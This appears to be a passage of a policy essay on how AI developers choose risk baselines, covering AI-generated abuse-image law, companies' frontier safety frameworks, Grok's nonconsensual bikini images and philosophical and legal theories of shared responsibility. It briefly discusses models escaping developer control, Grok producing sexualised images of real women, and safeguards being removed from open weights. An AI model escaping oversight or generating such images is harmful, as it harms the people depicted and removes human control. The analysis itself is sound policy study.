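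In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit issued the first major appeals ruling on AI images. Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg of using Stable Diffusion to make realistic sexual images of young children and sending some to a minor. The government concedes that the images don't depict any actual child and can't be linked to one. *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) held that the government couldn't prosecute him for possessing the images at home, because a 1969 Supreme Court decision protects the private possession of obscene material and the Court had made an exception only for images of real children. The judges had "some concerns" about where these cases draw the line, but said that only the Supreme Court could move it.

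The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor still stand. Anyone who generates an image at home has also produced it, so the protection is narrow in practice.

Abuse images in a model's training data might tie its "virtual" pictures to real abuse. According to Berkemeyer, in *You Can't Be Charged For Possessing AI Child Porn, Court Rules*, the court noted this possibility, but the government hadn't developed the argument. If another court accepted it, the fact that no real child appears in the picture might no longer settle the case. Kantra (2026), in *Judges rule AI child abuse images are protected in your own home*, reports that two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court to revisit its 2002 decision. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, also wants the Court to clarify the law.

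### The UK and the European Union

An image can be illegal in Britain even if no child was abused to make it, so a defendant gains nothing by showing that his images replaced real ones. Since 1994 the law has treated a realistic fake, or "pseudo-photograph", in the same way as a photograph, and a separate offence introduced in 2009 covers drawings and other unrealistic images. When the IWF reviewed images from a dark-web forum in 2024, it judged 90% realistic enough to fall under the stricter law on photographs and pseudo-photographs, according to YJLC's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025).

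Parliament has since also banned AI models adapted to make such images. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), citing The Guardian, gives the maximum sentence as five years. The offence applies before anyone has made an image, so prosecutors don't have to show that a particular image harmed a particular child.

The EU's current directive, from 2011, comes closer to accepting the baseline of real abuse. It lets member states exempt realistic images of children who don't exist if the person who made them keeps them for private use, there is no risk that they will spread, and nobody used real abuse material to make them. In March 2026 negotiators were still working on a replacement that would criminalise the creation, possession and supply of models designed to produce CSAM. The IWF (2025) has urged them to close a loophole in the proposals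 and wants AI-generated CSAM to be a crime in every form. If the exemption survives, its last condition could be hard to meet, because few users of image generators know what the developers trained them on.

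## Other AI models as the baseline

A company preparing to release a model can compare it with those already available, including its competitors'. If one of them is equally dangerous, the new model seems to add little risk. In the invented example of the two image generators, this reasoning let each company report that its product added few fakes, although the two products together had made the problem ten times larger. Several of the largest AI companies nevertheless use this comparison when deciding how heavily to guard models that could help people make weapons or break into computer networks.

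### How total risk can climb while each release looks safe

Chen and Alaga (2025) write in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that a developer can measure a new model against either a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, or a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available.

The gap between the two baselines grows with every release. Suppose that companies release one model after another, and each raises the total risk of some kind of attack by 5%. Each increase is modest when measured against earlier models, but the increases compound, and after ten releases the risk is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times what it was at the start.

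| Release | Increase over a post-AI baseline | Increase over a pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |
| 20th | 5% | 165% |

If every company promised not to release a model that raises risk by 10% or more, no release in the table would break the promise under a post-AI baseline, but the second would under a pre-AI baseline.

A company can also stay under a post-AI limit by releasing a model in smaller steps. A model that raised risk by 12% would break the 10% rule, but the company could release the same model as two upgrades that raise risk by about 5.8% each. Increases also compound across companies. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, it goes up by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year, while each company's own contribution stays tiny.

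Nobody has measured how much a typical release adds, and defences may improve between releases, so these percentages only illustrate the mechanism. The mechanism also works only if the increases last. They do for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them, but the developer of a closed model can withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards.

A mediocre chatbot released today would look dangerous against a pre-AI baseline, because it would add a great deal to the tools of 2023. Yet withholding it would change almost nothing, because people could use a better one. A post-AI baseline is therefore the right one for estimating what a single company would achieve by holding back a single model, but not for deciding whether AI companies have together made attacks too easy. A post-AI figure is misleading if a company uses it to reassure people about total risk.

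Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They recommend that companies state their baseline, publish more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

### What the companies' policies allow

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published one. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found that at least six of them took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. Four of those six, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, have since revised their frameworks.

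OpenAI has the most explicit clause, in a section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* headed "Marginal risk", which dates from April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It sets these conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
- It must judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
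- It must announce the change publicly.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because it only requires OpenAI to be more protective than the worst company. If a rival blocked 40% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 95% to blocking 50% and still meet it. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent that drop, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

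The comparison also applies outside emergencies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rules for deciding whether its safeguards for a dangerous model are good enough. One factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", which OpenAI assesses by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies guard them.

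Anthropic has changed its policy the most. At the time of GovAI's review, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, with one exception. If a competitor passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

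In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise. The latest revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that the company cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Its own plans include maintaining or improving its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons.

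Anthropic also set rules for using the marginal-risk argument. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it goes ahead partly because its share of that risk is small, it must publish an analysis that compares its models and safeguards with competitors', explains how the comparison affected the decision, and describes the benefits of going ahead and what the company did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is limited.

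Reactions to the new policy were mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judged that honesty about constraints was better, on balance, than commitments the company wouldn't keep, but that the effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Both descriptions fit, because the rules on publishing give outsiders more to check than the old exception did, but they govern how Anthropic explains a risky decision and don't prevent it from making one.

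Google DeepMind still compares its models with competitors'. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), when a model reaches a level that could help people do severe harm, the company considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the risk added by its own release "likely low". It may also treat its protection against theft as adequate if it matches what others do for similar models, whereas OpenAI has to stay ahead of them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, welcomes its higher security standard for misuse but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Deciding whether a rival's safeguards are weak requires this kind of judgement.

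Until 2026, Meta used the most permissive test. Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. "Uniquely enable" meant that the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Once a second company had an equally dangerous model, neither model would have met this definition, however much help each could give an attacker.

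Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the old one in April 2026, instead tests whether a model would "substantially contribute to" a catastrophe by being a material factor in it. A model can be a material factor even if another would have served as well, so the new test mostly closes the loophole. The old wording remains in one of the two ways a model can reach the top tier, "critical". Meta also softened its measures, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" for a critical model and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for a high-risk one. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous". That is a fair description of the test, which more models will fail, but Meta now has more freedom to develop or deploy the models that do.

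Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still considers how much a model adds to the tools and information currently available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. It mentions no other kind of model from other companies. Open-weight models are a firmer baseline than a competitor's chatbot, which might have better safeguards next month. Amazon's February 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, compares a model with public research and existing tools such as internet search, but doesn't make clear whether other AI models count as tools.

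### Two baselines in one policy

The companies also need a baseline for deciding whether a model is dangerous in the first place, and most of them leave recent AI out of it. OpenAI sets its baseline for biological and chemical weapons in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law.

| Company | Baseline for judging danger | Where competitors' models come in |
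|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021, for novices making known biological or chemical threats | It may relax its safeguards under the conditions listed above |
| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, for new chemical or biological weapons | They can help justify going ahead |
| Google DeepMind | No generative AI, for misuse | They can support a finding that a release adds little risk |
| Meta | No general-purpose AI, for choosing which catastrophes to cover | Control groups in its uplift studies may use them |
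| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information | Open-weight models count as available tools |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | Unclear |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind thus use a pre-AI baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but allow a post-AI baseline when deciding how to respond. This partly solves the problem of compounding increases. A rival's release doesn't make a company's own model count as less dangerous, because the baseline for danger doesn't move. But the release can lead the company to weaken its safeguards against misuse.

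The pre-AI baselines also differ from one another. Anthropic's includes the best models of 2023, such as GPT-4, so it already assumes some help from a chatbot, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's assume none. Meta uses both a pre-AI baseline and one that includes other AI models. It considers only catastrophes that nobody could currently cause without general-purpose AI, but it defines an uplift study as one whose control group has currently available resources, including existing AI models. If that group had a rival's chatbot, the study could find little uplift from a Meta model that greatly outperformed the tools of 2021.

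### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI compared gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, with competitors' open models when it released them in August 2025. Anyone could retrain the gpt-oss models to ignore their safeguards, so OpenAI's researchers first simulated a worst-case attacker by training a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking.

The altered model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger threshold. The altered model was slightly better at biology than other developers' open-weight models in some tests, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

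Open-weight rivals were a reasonable baseline for the decision to release gpt-oss, because nobody could withdraw them, and the comparison with o3 added a limit that did not depend on competitors. But small increases like the one found in biology can compound. The next developer of an open model can include gpt-oss in its baseline, so its comparison would show only the increase over gpt-oss.

### What the EU Code of Practice allows

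The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It deals separately with safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and security mitigations, such as protecting its weights from theft. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code appears to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding on security mitigations. They find it less clear whether a company may use competitors' models as the baseline for safety mitigations.

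There is good reason to treat weight security and refusals differently. A thief gains little by stealing a model's weights if equally capable ones are free to download, so expensive security around them protects little. But refusals affect everyone who uses a chatbot, including people who would never download a model. A company that wanted to weaken its refusals because a rival's chatbot refuses less could not safely assume that the Code permits it.

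### The case for matching competitors

Safeguards cost money, delay releases and sometimes block harmless requests. Suppose a company's chatbot frustrates biologists by refusing many questions about viruses, while an equally capable model answers all of them. An attacker who knows this will use the other model, so the refusals inconvenience biologists without making anyone safer.

Google DeepMind makes a related point about mitigations that work only if the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

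Williams and colleagues accept that the argument is intuitively reasonable but object that its premises are hard to establish and often false. Before relying on the argument, a company has to know that the rival model is as capable as its own and less well guarded. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them, because tests near the capability threshold were difficult to interpret.

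An outsider knows even less about a model than its developer does, because the developer may keep some safeguards confidential and others don't show in the model's answers. Companies can test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, which should reduce mistakes. But a company that gains by relaxing its own safeguards has a motive to overrate its rivals' abilities and underrate their precautions.

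### Do offenders know, can they switch, and can they combine?

Williams and colleagues point out that even if the company is right about its rival, total misuse stays the same only when offenders know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using the two models together.

They call the first condition questionable, because offenders may use the model they have heard of. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and all of them already use a well-known chatbot with strong safeguards. Half of them know that an obscure rival of equal ability has no safeguards, and 40 of those 50 manage to switch to it and get help. If the well-known company drops its safeguards to match, all 100 can get help, although its model is no more capable than the rival.

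Switching between chatbots is usually easy, since it takes little more than opening another account. Moving from a closed model to an open one can be harder because running a large model takes suitable hardware and some skill, though websites that host open models make it easier. Activity on other sites rose after MrDeepfakes closed, which suggests that committed offenders move. Casual offenders are less likely to, since they may have little interest in trying a second tool.

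These two conditions therefore hold best for well-funded groups that would test every model they could find, and worst for lone amateurs, who are also the most likely to depend on a model for expertise they lack.

Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. Suppose an attack has two steps. One model succeeds at the first step half the time and at the second a tenth of the time, and the other model has the reverse success rates. Either model alone gives an attacker a 5% chance of completing both steps, so a company comparing them would call them equal. An attacker who uses each model for the step it does best has a 25% chance. If one model was already unguarded, removing the safeguards from the other would raise the attacker's chance fivefold. Meta says it may test such combinations, which is the right precaution, but it does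 not commit to doing so.

All three conditions are about misuse, but some harms happen to ordinary users, for example when a chatbot gives bad medical advice or encourages someone who is suicidal. Those users weren't looking for the most dangerous model, so a second careless chatbot harms its own customers in addition to those of the first, and the company behind it can't excuse that harm by pointing to its competitors.

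A model that might escape its developer's control adds risk even if similar models already exist. If one such model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a second, independent one with the same chance brings the total to almost 2%. Google DeepMind's framework is consistent with this, since it lists competitors' models among the considerations for releasing a model that people could misuse, but not for releasing one that might undermine human control.

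### Races to the bottom and risk creep

Williams and colleagues describe two ways safety standards could erode even if every company judged its rivals correctly. In a race to the bottom, one careless company weakens its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid losing customers, so the least responsible developer becomes the baseline for all of them. In a slower process, often called risk creep, each company relaxes its safeguards a little and correctly judges that its own change is small, but no one tracks the total.

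Anthropic tries to counter this with commitments meant to raise the level of protection. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their overall level of protection. If one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though this need not involve a delay.

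The first two commitments cover only models that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, so they would not apply to a weaker model that could still help someone make a biological weapon. They also depend on good evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Anthropic is bound to match its competitors only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, so when it can't tell, it decides for itself. OpenAI's clause has the opposite default, because OpenAI may not lower its safeguards until it has confirmed that a competitor is careless. Anthropic does say that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

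### How the risks from several developers overlap

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether as a reason to build a dangerous system. They point out that people don't usually accept "others do it too" from someone who endangers lives. They also argue that each developer's share of the risk would still be too large. There are only three to ten leading AI developers, depending on how one counts, so if they share the risk equally, each is responsible for between a third and a tenth of it. Dividing a risk of human extinction by ten would not make it acceptable.

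Small, independent risks nearly add together. If each of three developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 2.97%, and it would fall by about a third if one developer withdrew.

Using other AI models as the baseline fails for large risks, because the risks overlap. In a deliberately bleak example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made it safe, and a safe AI would stop later unsafe ones. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 99.2%, so the chance of disaster is 90% of that, or 89.28%. With two developers, those chances are 96% and 86.4%, so the third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to the chance of disaster.

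Any one of the three could therefore correctly say that its withdrawal would reduce the danger by less than three percentage points, even though the three together are the source of the entire 89.28%. The correction makes each company's margin smaller than the critics assumed, but it strengthens their larger point, because it shows that a marginal figure is a poor measure of a shared danger. If all three agreed to stop, the risk in the example would fall to zero. The calculation for one company leaves out that agreement and the possibility that an extra competitor makes the others hurry.

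A real estimate would need adjustments in both directions. Developers use similar technology, so their successes and failures would probably be correlated, which further reduces each company's marginal effect. But more competition may increase that effect by leading all of them to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

### Grok and its rivals

In January 2026 Elon Musk suggested that rivals' tools could do what Grok was doing to photographs of women on X. This applies the argument for matching competitors to a harm that had already happened, and it can be tested against GovAI's conditions.

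Musk's baseline holds only if the people who used Grok would otherwise have known of another tool and switched to it. Some did know of one, but Musk had advertised Grok's image editing with a bikini picture of himself, and many of its users had probably never looked for a nudifying website. Even those who knew of one might not have switched, because the websites charged a fee and, unlike Grok, did not provide an audience. On the one day for which there is a count, Grok produced far more images than the five leading rival websites combined.

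The comparison also fails before the three conditions are considered, because it assumes that rivals were no better guarded. Even the Spectator's commentator granted that other chatbots and photo editors had added safeguards. Open-weight models and nudifying websites still had few or none, so Musk's point holds for a determined offender. For everyone else, a baseline of rivals' tools must account for the effort of finding and using them.

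## Whether "someone else would have done it" reduces responsibility

Musk's remark about rival tools had some basis. NPR's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) cites a report in Wired that new image models from Google and OpenAI could also edit photos to put people in bikinis. Suppose he had been completely right, and anyone Grok refused would have got the same picture from another company within minutes. Grok would then have added no pictures to the total, but it wouldn't follow that xAI bore no responsibility.

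An accurate baseline is enough to estimate how much harm an act adds, but responsibility for the harm also depends on what people did, what they knew and what they owed to others. Philosophers and judges have long argued about how much the baseline should count in assigning responsibility.

### Harm as a difference

Marginal risk is an application of the comparative account of harm, under which an act harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit defends a version that adds up the gains and losses of everyone affected.

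One of his examples shows the appeal of the comparative account. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them, and five, including you, are willing to go. You could instead save ten other people elsewhere on your own. If all five stand on the platform and split the credit equally, your share is 20 lives, which looks better than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so the ten people died needlessly. The comparative account correctly implies that you should save the ten, because it counts the difference you make rather than your share of the credit.

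The comparative account has more trouble when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, then neither gunman made a difference, given what the other did. The account therefore implies that neither harmed him.

Some philosophers would give up the comparative account here, but Parfit keeps it and gives up the assumption that only an act's own effects can make it wrong. He argues that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The gunmen together killed the man, so both acted wrongly.

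The man would also have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, so the set needs a limit. Parfit limits it to the smallest group that would have prevented the harm if all its members had acted differently, which excludes Astaire.

Each of the two companies in the invented example of rival image generators could truthfully say that its own product added little. By Parfit's rule they still cause the harm together, because most of the fakes would not exist if both had installed safeguards. A third company whose generator refuses such requests is not part of the group that causes the harm, just as Astaire is not in Parfit's example. If Google and OpenAI had really been doing the same as xAI, as Musk claimed in his reply, xAI would still have been in the group, along with them.

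The rule is harder to apply once it includes the users. For a single fake, the smallest group that could have prevented it is the one user who requested it, which seems to excuse both companies. But if 100,000 users make fakes, the smallest group that could have prevented them is the two companies, and the users seem to be excused. Neither result is believable, so the size of the group can't determine whether a toolmaker shares responsibility for a wrong.

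Another of Parfit's rescue cases, in which the lift needs all four people and nobody is in reserve, is a better guide. If the credit is divided, each person saves 25 lives, so someone who could save 50 people elsewhere would seem right to leave, although the hundred miners would then die. Parfit concludes that each of the four saves all hundred, with the help of the others. Similarly, if a harmful picture needs both a user who asks for it and a company that makes it, each can be responsible for all of the harm. X was right that users who request illegal images should answer for them, but that doesn't reduce the responsibility of X and xAI.

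### Glover's weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) is about the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover points out that hired killers and torturers could say the same, because someone else would always take their jobs.

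Glover thinks that asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't refute the excuse, because the full question is "what if everyone took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it?" The answer to that question is that nothing would change.

Glover treats the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter as a separate argument, and in most cases a bad one. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit leaves believing he has harmed no one, although the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid. Glover concludes that people should divide a harm that comes in degrees among the acts that cause it, so if a hundred acts together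 make a noticeable difference, each causes a hundredth of it.

Companies that each raise the risk of an attack by a barely noticeable amount are in the bandits' position. Parfit makes a related point about probabilities. Each component of a nuclear reactor might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically on any day. If engineers ignored chances that small, and there were many reactors with many such components, a catastrophe would follow fairly soon.

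Dividing the harm doesn't help with the weapons scientist, though. His replacement would do the same work, so the difference he makes is zero, not small. Glover therefore looks at the side effects of taking the job:

- The scientist could look for more useful research, while whoever takes the job in his place might not have cared whether their work was useful.
- A refusal on principle can slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues. A candidate who merely fails to get the job has no such effect.
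- If he takes the job while disapproving of it, he has to keep up a pretence, which may spread to the rest of his life.
- His choice can start or feed a spiral, in which the number of people doing something leads others to join in or drop out.

Glover thinks these effects usually, but not always, defeat the excuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have good reason to take the job.

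Glover remarks that it could matter enormously if someone like Bertrand Russell broke with the majority, and the leading AI developers are similarly prominent in their industry. When one of them drops a safeguard, others may treat that as permission to do the same. The race to the bottom that Williams and colleagues describe is a spiral in Glover's sense.

### When the difference should decide

Glover still holds that consequences should decide, despite the side effects. He criticises what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's statement that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks people who follow the principle strictly may avoid taking part in wrongdoing but leave others worse off.

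The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a traveller in South America who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If the traveller agrees to shoot one, the soldiers will free the rest. Williams denied that accepting was obviously right. Glover thinks the traveller should accept, because nineteen more captives would die if the traveller refused.

Parfit reaches a similar verdict in a case of poisoning. One man tricks another into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A bystander can save a third person, but only by doing something that will kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the bystander should do it, and that the poisoner is the real murderer.

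In all these cases, acting on the difference saves somebody: the ten people elsewhere, the nineteen captives or the third person. The gunmen, by contrast, save nobody by firing. This suggests that a company that wants to relax a safeguard because a competitor has none should ask whether doing so would serve a legitimate interest. If the safeguard stops biologists from getting answers that attackers can already get elsewhere, relaxing it helps the biologists, and the comparison with the competitor deserves weight. If the safeguard stops people from making fake nude images of strangers, relaxing it serves no legitimate interest, and the competitor's conduct no more excuses the company than one gunman's shot excuses the other's.

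A company that builds powerful AI because less careful developers would otherwise lead the field is closer to Williams's traveller. But unlike the traveller, who knew what the soldiers would do if he refused, the company has to guess what its competitors would do, and it profits if it guesses that they would go ahead.

### The but-for test and the asbestos cases

English law has a version of the comparative account. A person who sues for damages normally has to prove that the damage would probably not have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct, as Lord Phillips explained in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011).

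Judges have noticed that this but-for test has the same problem with the gunmen. *The law of causation*, a commentary on a later judgment, describes two examples they discussed. In one, two hunters shoot a hiker at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, so under the test neither hunter caused the death. In the other, twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen could have done it, so nobody's push was necessary or sufficient.

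Williams and colleagues apply this to AI with an example about asbestos. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines over his career, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, an incurable cancer. Each mine's operator can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill whatever that mine did. Four of the five mines would have had to protect him to prevent the disease, and any four would do, so there is no unique smallest group to hold responsible. Parfit acknowledges that his rule needs an addition for such cases.

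Williams and colleagues point out that courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable. They think AI companies could also be held liable when several models contribute to one person's harm, for instance through fake intimate images, but they do not give a full legal analysis.

The leading English judgment on mesothelioma supports them only in part. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), three men had breathed asbestos dust at more than one workplace because more than one company had failed to protect them. Scientists could not determine whose dust had caused the disease. The Court of Appeal rejected the claims because nobody could prove that any particular company had probably caused it. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously reversed that decision.

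The difficulty in *Fairchild* was proof. One company's dust might have caused the whole disease and another's none of it, and perfect evidence would then have cleared the second company. In the example of the five mines, perfect evidence would only confirm that no single mine made a difference.

The judges' reasons, however, apply beyond the facts of the case. The British Asbestos Newsletter's *Humane Decision by House of Lords in Fairchild Case* (2002) quotes Lord Bingham's warning that an employer could otherwise gain "complete immunity" from mesothelioma claims by hiring only workers whom others had already exposed to too much dust. Lord Rodger added that the defendants were in effect arguing that the men had no case because all the defendants were wrongdoers. On that argument, a man's chance of compensation would have shrunk with each additional negligent employer he had worked for. AI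 companies that use one another as the baseline would benefit in the same way, because each new unguarded model would reduce every company's responsibility.

The rule that grew out of *Fairchild* covers even small additions to risk. Enid Costello's work for the company Greif raised her asbestos exposure 18% above what she would have breathed in from the general environment. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the chance that Greif's dust caused her mesothelioma was about 15%. The court rejected Greif's argument that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled her exposure.

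But the rule is an exception. In the House of Lords' *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), Lord Hoffmann noted that the court had narrowly refused to extend such liability to all medical negligence. The judges also limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Later that year, Parliament made any employer who wrongfully and materially increased the risk of mesothelioma liable for the full amount. That employer can seek a contribution from the others, which partly addresses the unfairness of paying alone, but it can't escape liability by naming them. Musk's complaint that governments had singled out X might justify similar action against other companies, but it is no defence for X.

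In the asbestos cases, the other mines exposed the worker, but no other company's model helped make the Grok picture. The rival's contribution is therefore hypothetical, which also weakens the excuse.

### What a toolmaker answers for

The employers in these cases exposed the workers directly, whereas a toolmaker is one step further from the harm because a user decides to cause it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, relies on this distinction in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. Howard argues that the creator of a model can't ensure that nobody uses it for harm, any more than the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor could. If the law made creators liable, he writes, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build such tools. He wants governments to regulate risky uses instead, in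 areas such as health care and critical infrastructure.

Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, took the opposite view about Grok. He told NPR that users were not solely responsible, because the pictures would not exist "if not for … the tool they made".

Winters's point has two problems as a but-for claim. First, Musk can reply that another tool would have made a similar picture. Second, many frauds would not have happened but for an email program, yet hardly anyone blames its developer. The argument also needs a breach of duty, as in the asbestos cases, where Lord Bingham's reasoning assumed that each company had failed in its duty to protect the worker. A company that took proper care would not have been liable, however much dust the others produced.

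A toolmaker's responsibility, then, depends in large part on whether it took reasonable care. Reasonable care doesn't require preventing every misuse, which Howard is right to say no developer can do. Competitors' conduct matters here mainly as evidence of what is practical, and it can count against the company that cites it. If other image tools block requests to undress strangers, xAI could have done so too.

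The comparison with a word processor also fails because xAI has far more control over how Grok is used than the developer of a word processor has over what people write. The developer never sees what people type, whereas xAI received every request to Grok and made every picture on its own servers. It could also switch off one kind of picture. When NPR reviewed Grok's public images in early January, it found that the chatbot had stopped making pictures of scantily clad women, though it sometimes still offered men in bikinis.

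xAI also had warning, since the problem was public knowledge months before the surge. Knowledge can hurt a careful company too, if it later lowers its standards. Williams and colleagues note that a company that guards against a risk, and then weakens its protections because a competitor has, will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Even Howard's proposal gives xAI little protection. xAI developed the model and also ran the application, Grok's image editing on X, so a law aimed at uses could apply to it, although social media is not among the areas Howard lists.

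His defence is much stronger for a general-purpose open-weight model, whose developer has no such control after release. The developer can still take care beforehand by testing the model and deciding whether to release it. Someone who shares a model fine-tuned to make fake nudes of one woman can't use the defence, because that tool has hardly any other purpose.

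## How the choice of baseline changes laws

Jeremy Howard's preference for regulating risky uses instead of tools depends on a baseline, which is what people who misuse a tool would do without it. If they would do the same harm with another tool, banning one tool achieves little, and the state does better to punish the harmful act. Regulating the tool makes sense if most of them would otherwise do no harm. Legislators seldom state their baseline, so readers usually have to infer it from the wording of the law.

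### Open weights

The US executive order of 2023 led the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, to report on models with open weights. In July 2024 the agency recommended that the government monitor these models but not restrict them (NTIA, 2024). Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, notes that the agency considered marginal risks and benefits and found too little evidence to justify restrictions.

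NTIA chose to let companies keep releasing model weights while the size of the added risk was unknown. Someone more concerned that released weights cannot be recalled could have read the same evidence and asked developers to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

If regulators use closed models as the baseline and count only the risk that open-weight models add, weaker safeguards on closed models also make open ones look safer.

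NTIA's recommendations, listed in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, include measuring how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, and restricting access if the evidence later justifies it. The lag gives officials time to study how people misuse a closed model before anyone can download an equivalent. But if testers need four months to establish that a capability is dangerous and the government then needs six to write a rule, a nine-month lag would mean the rule arrives a month after the weights.

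The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged American companies to release open models, partly so that other countries would build on them instead of Chinese ones. The plan's baseline is a world in which Chinese companies release their weights whatever Americans do. The market for sexual deepfakes offers some support for this. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that at least two popular nudifying websites sent users' photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. American limits on releasing weights would not have stopped these websites. Such limits might still matter for the most capable models, if Chinese companies had nothing equivalent to release.

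### What counts as public information in California

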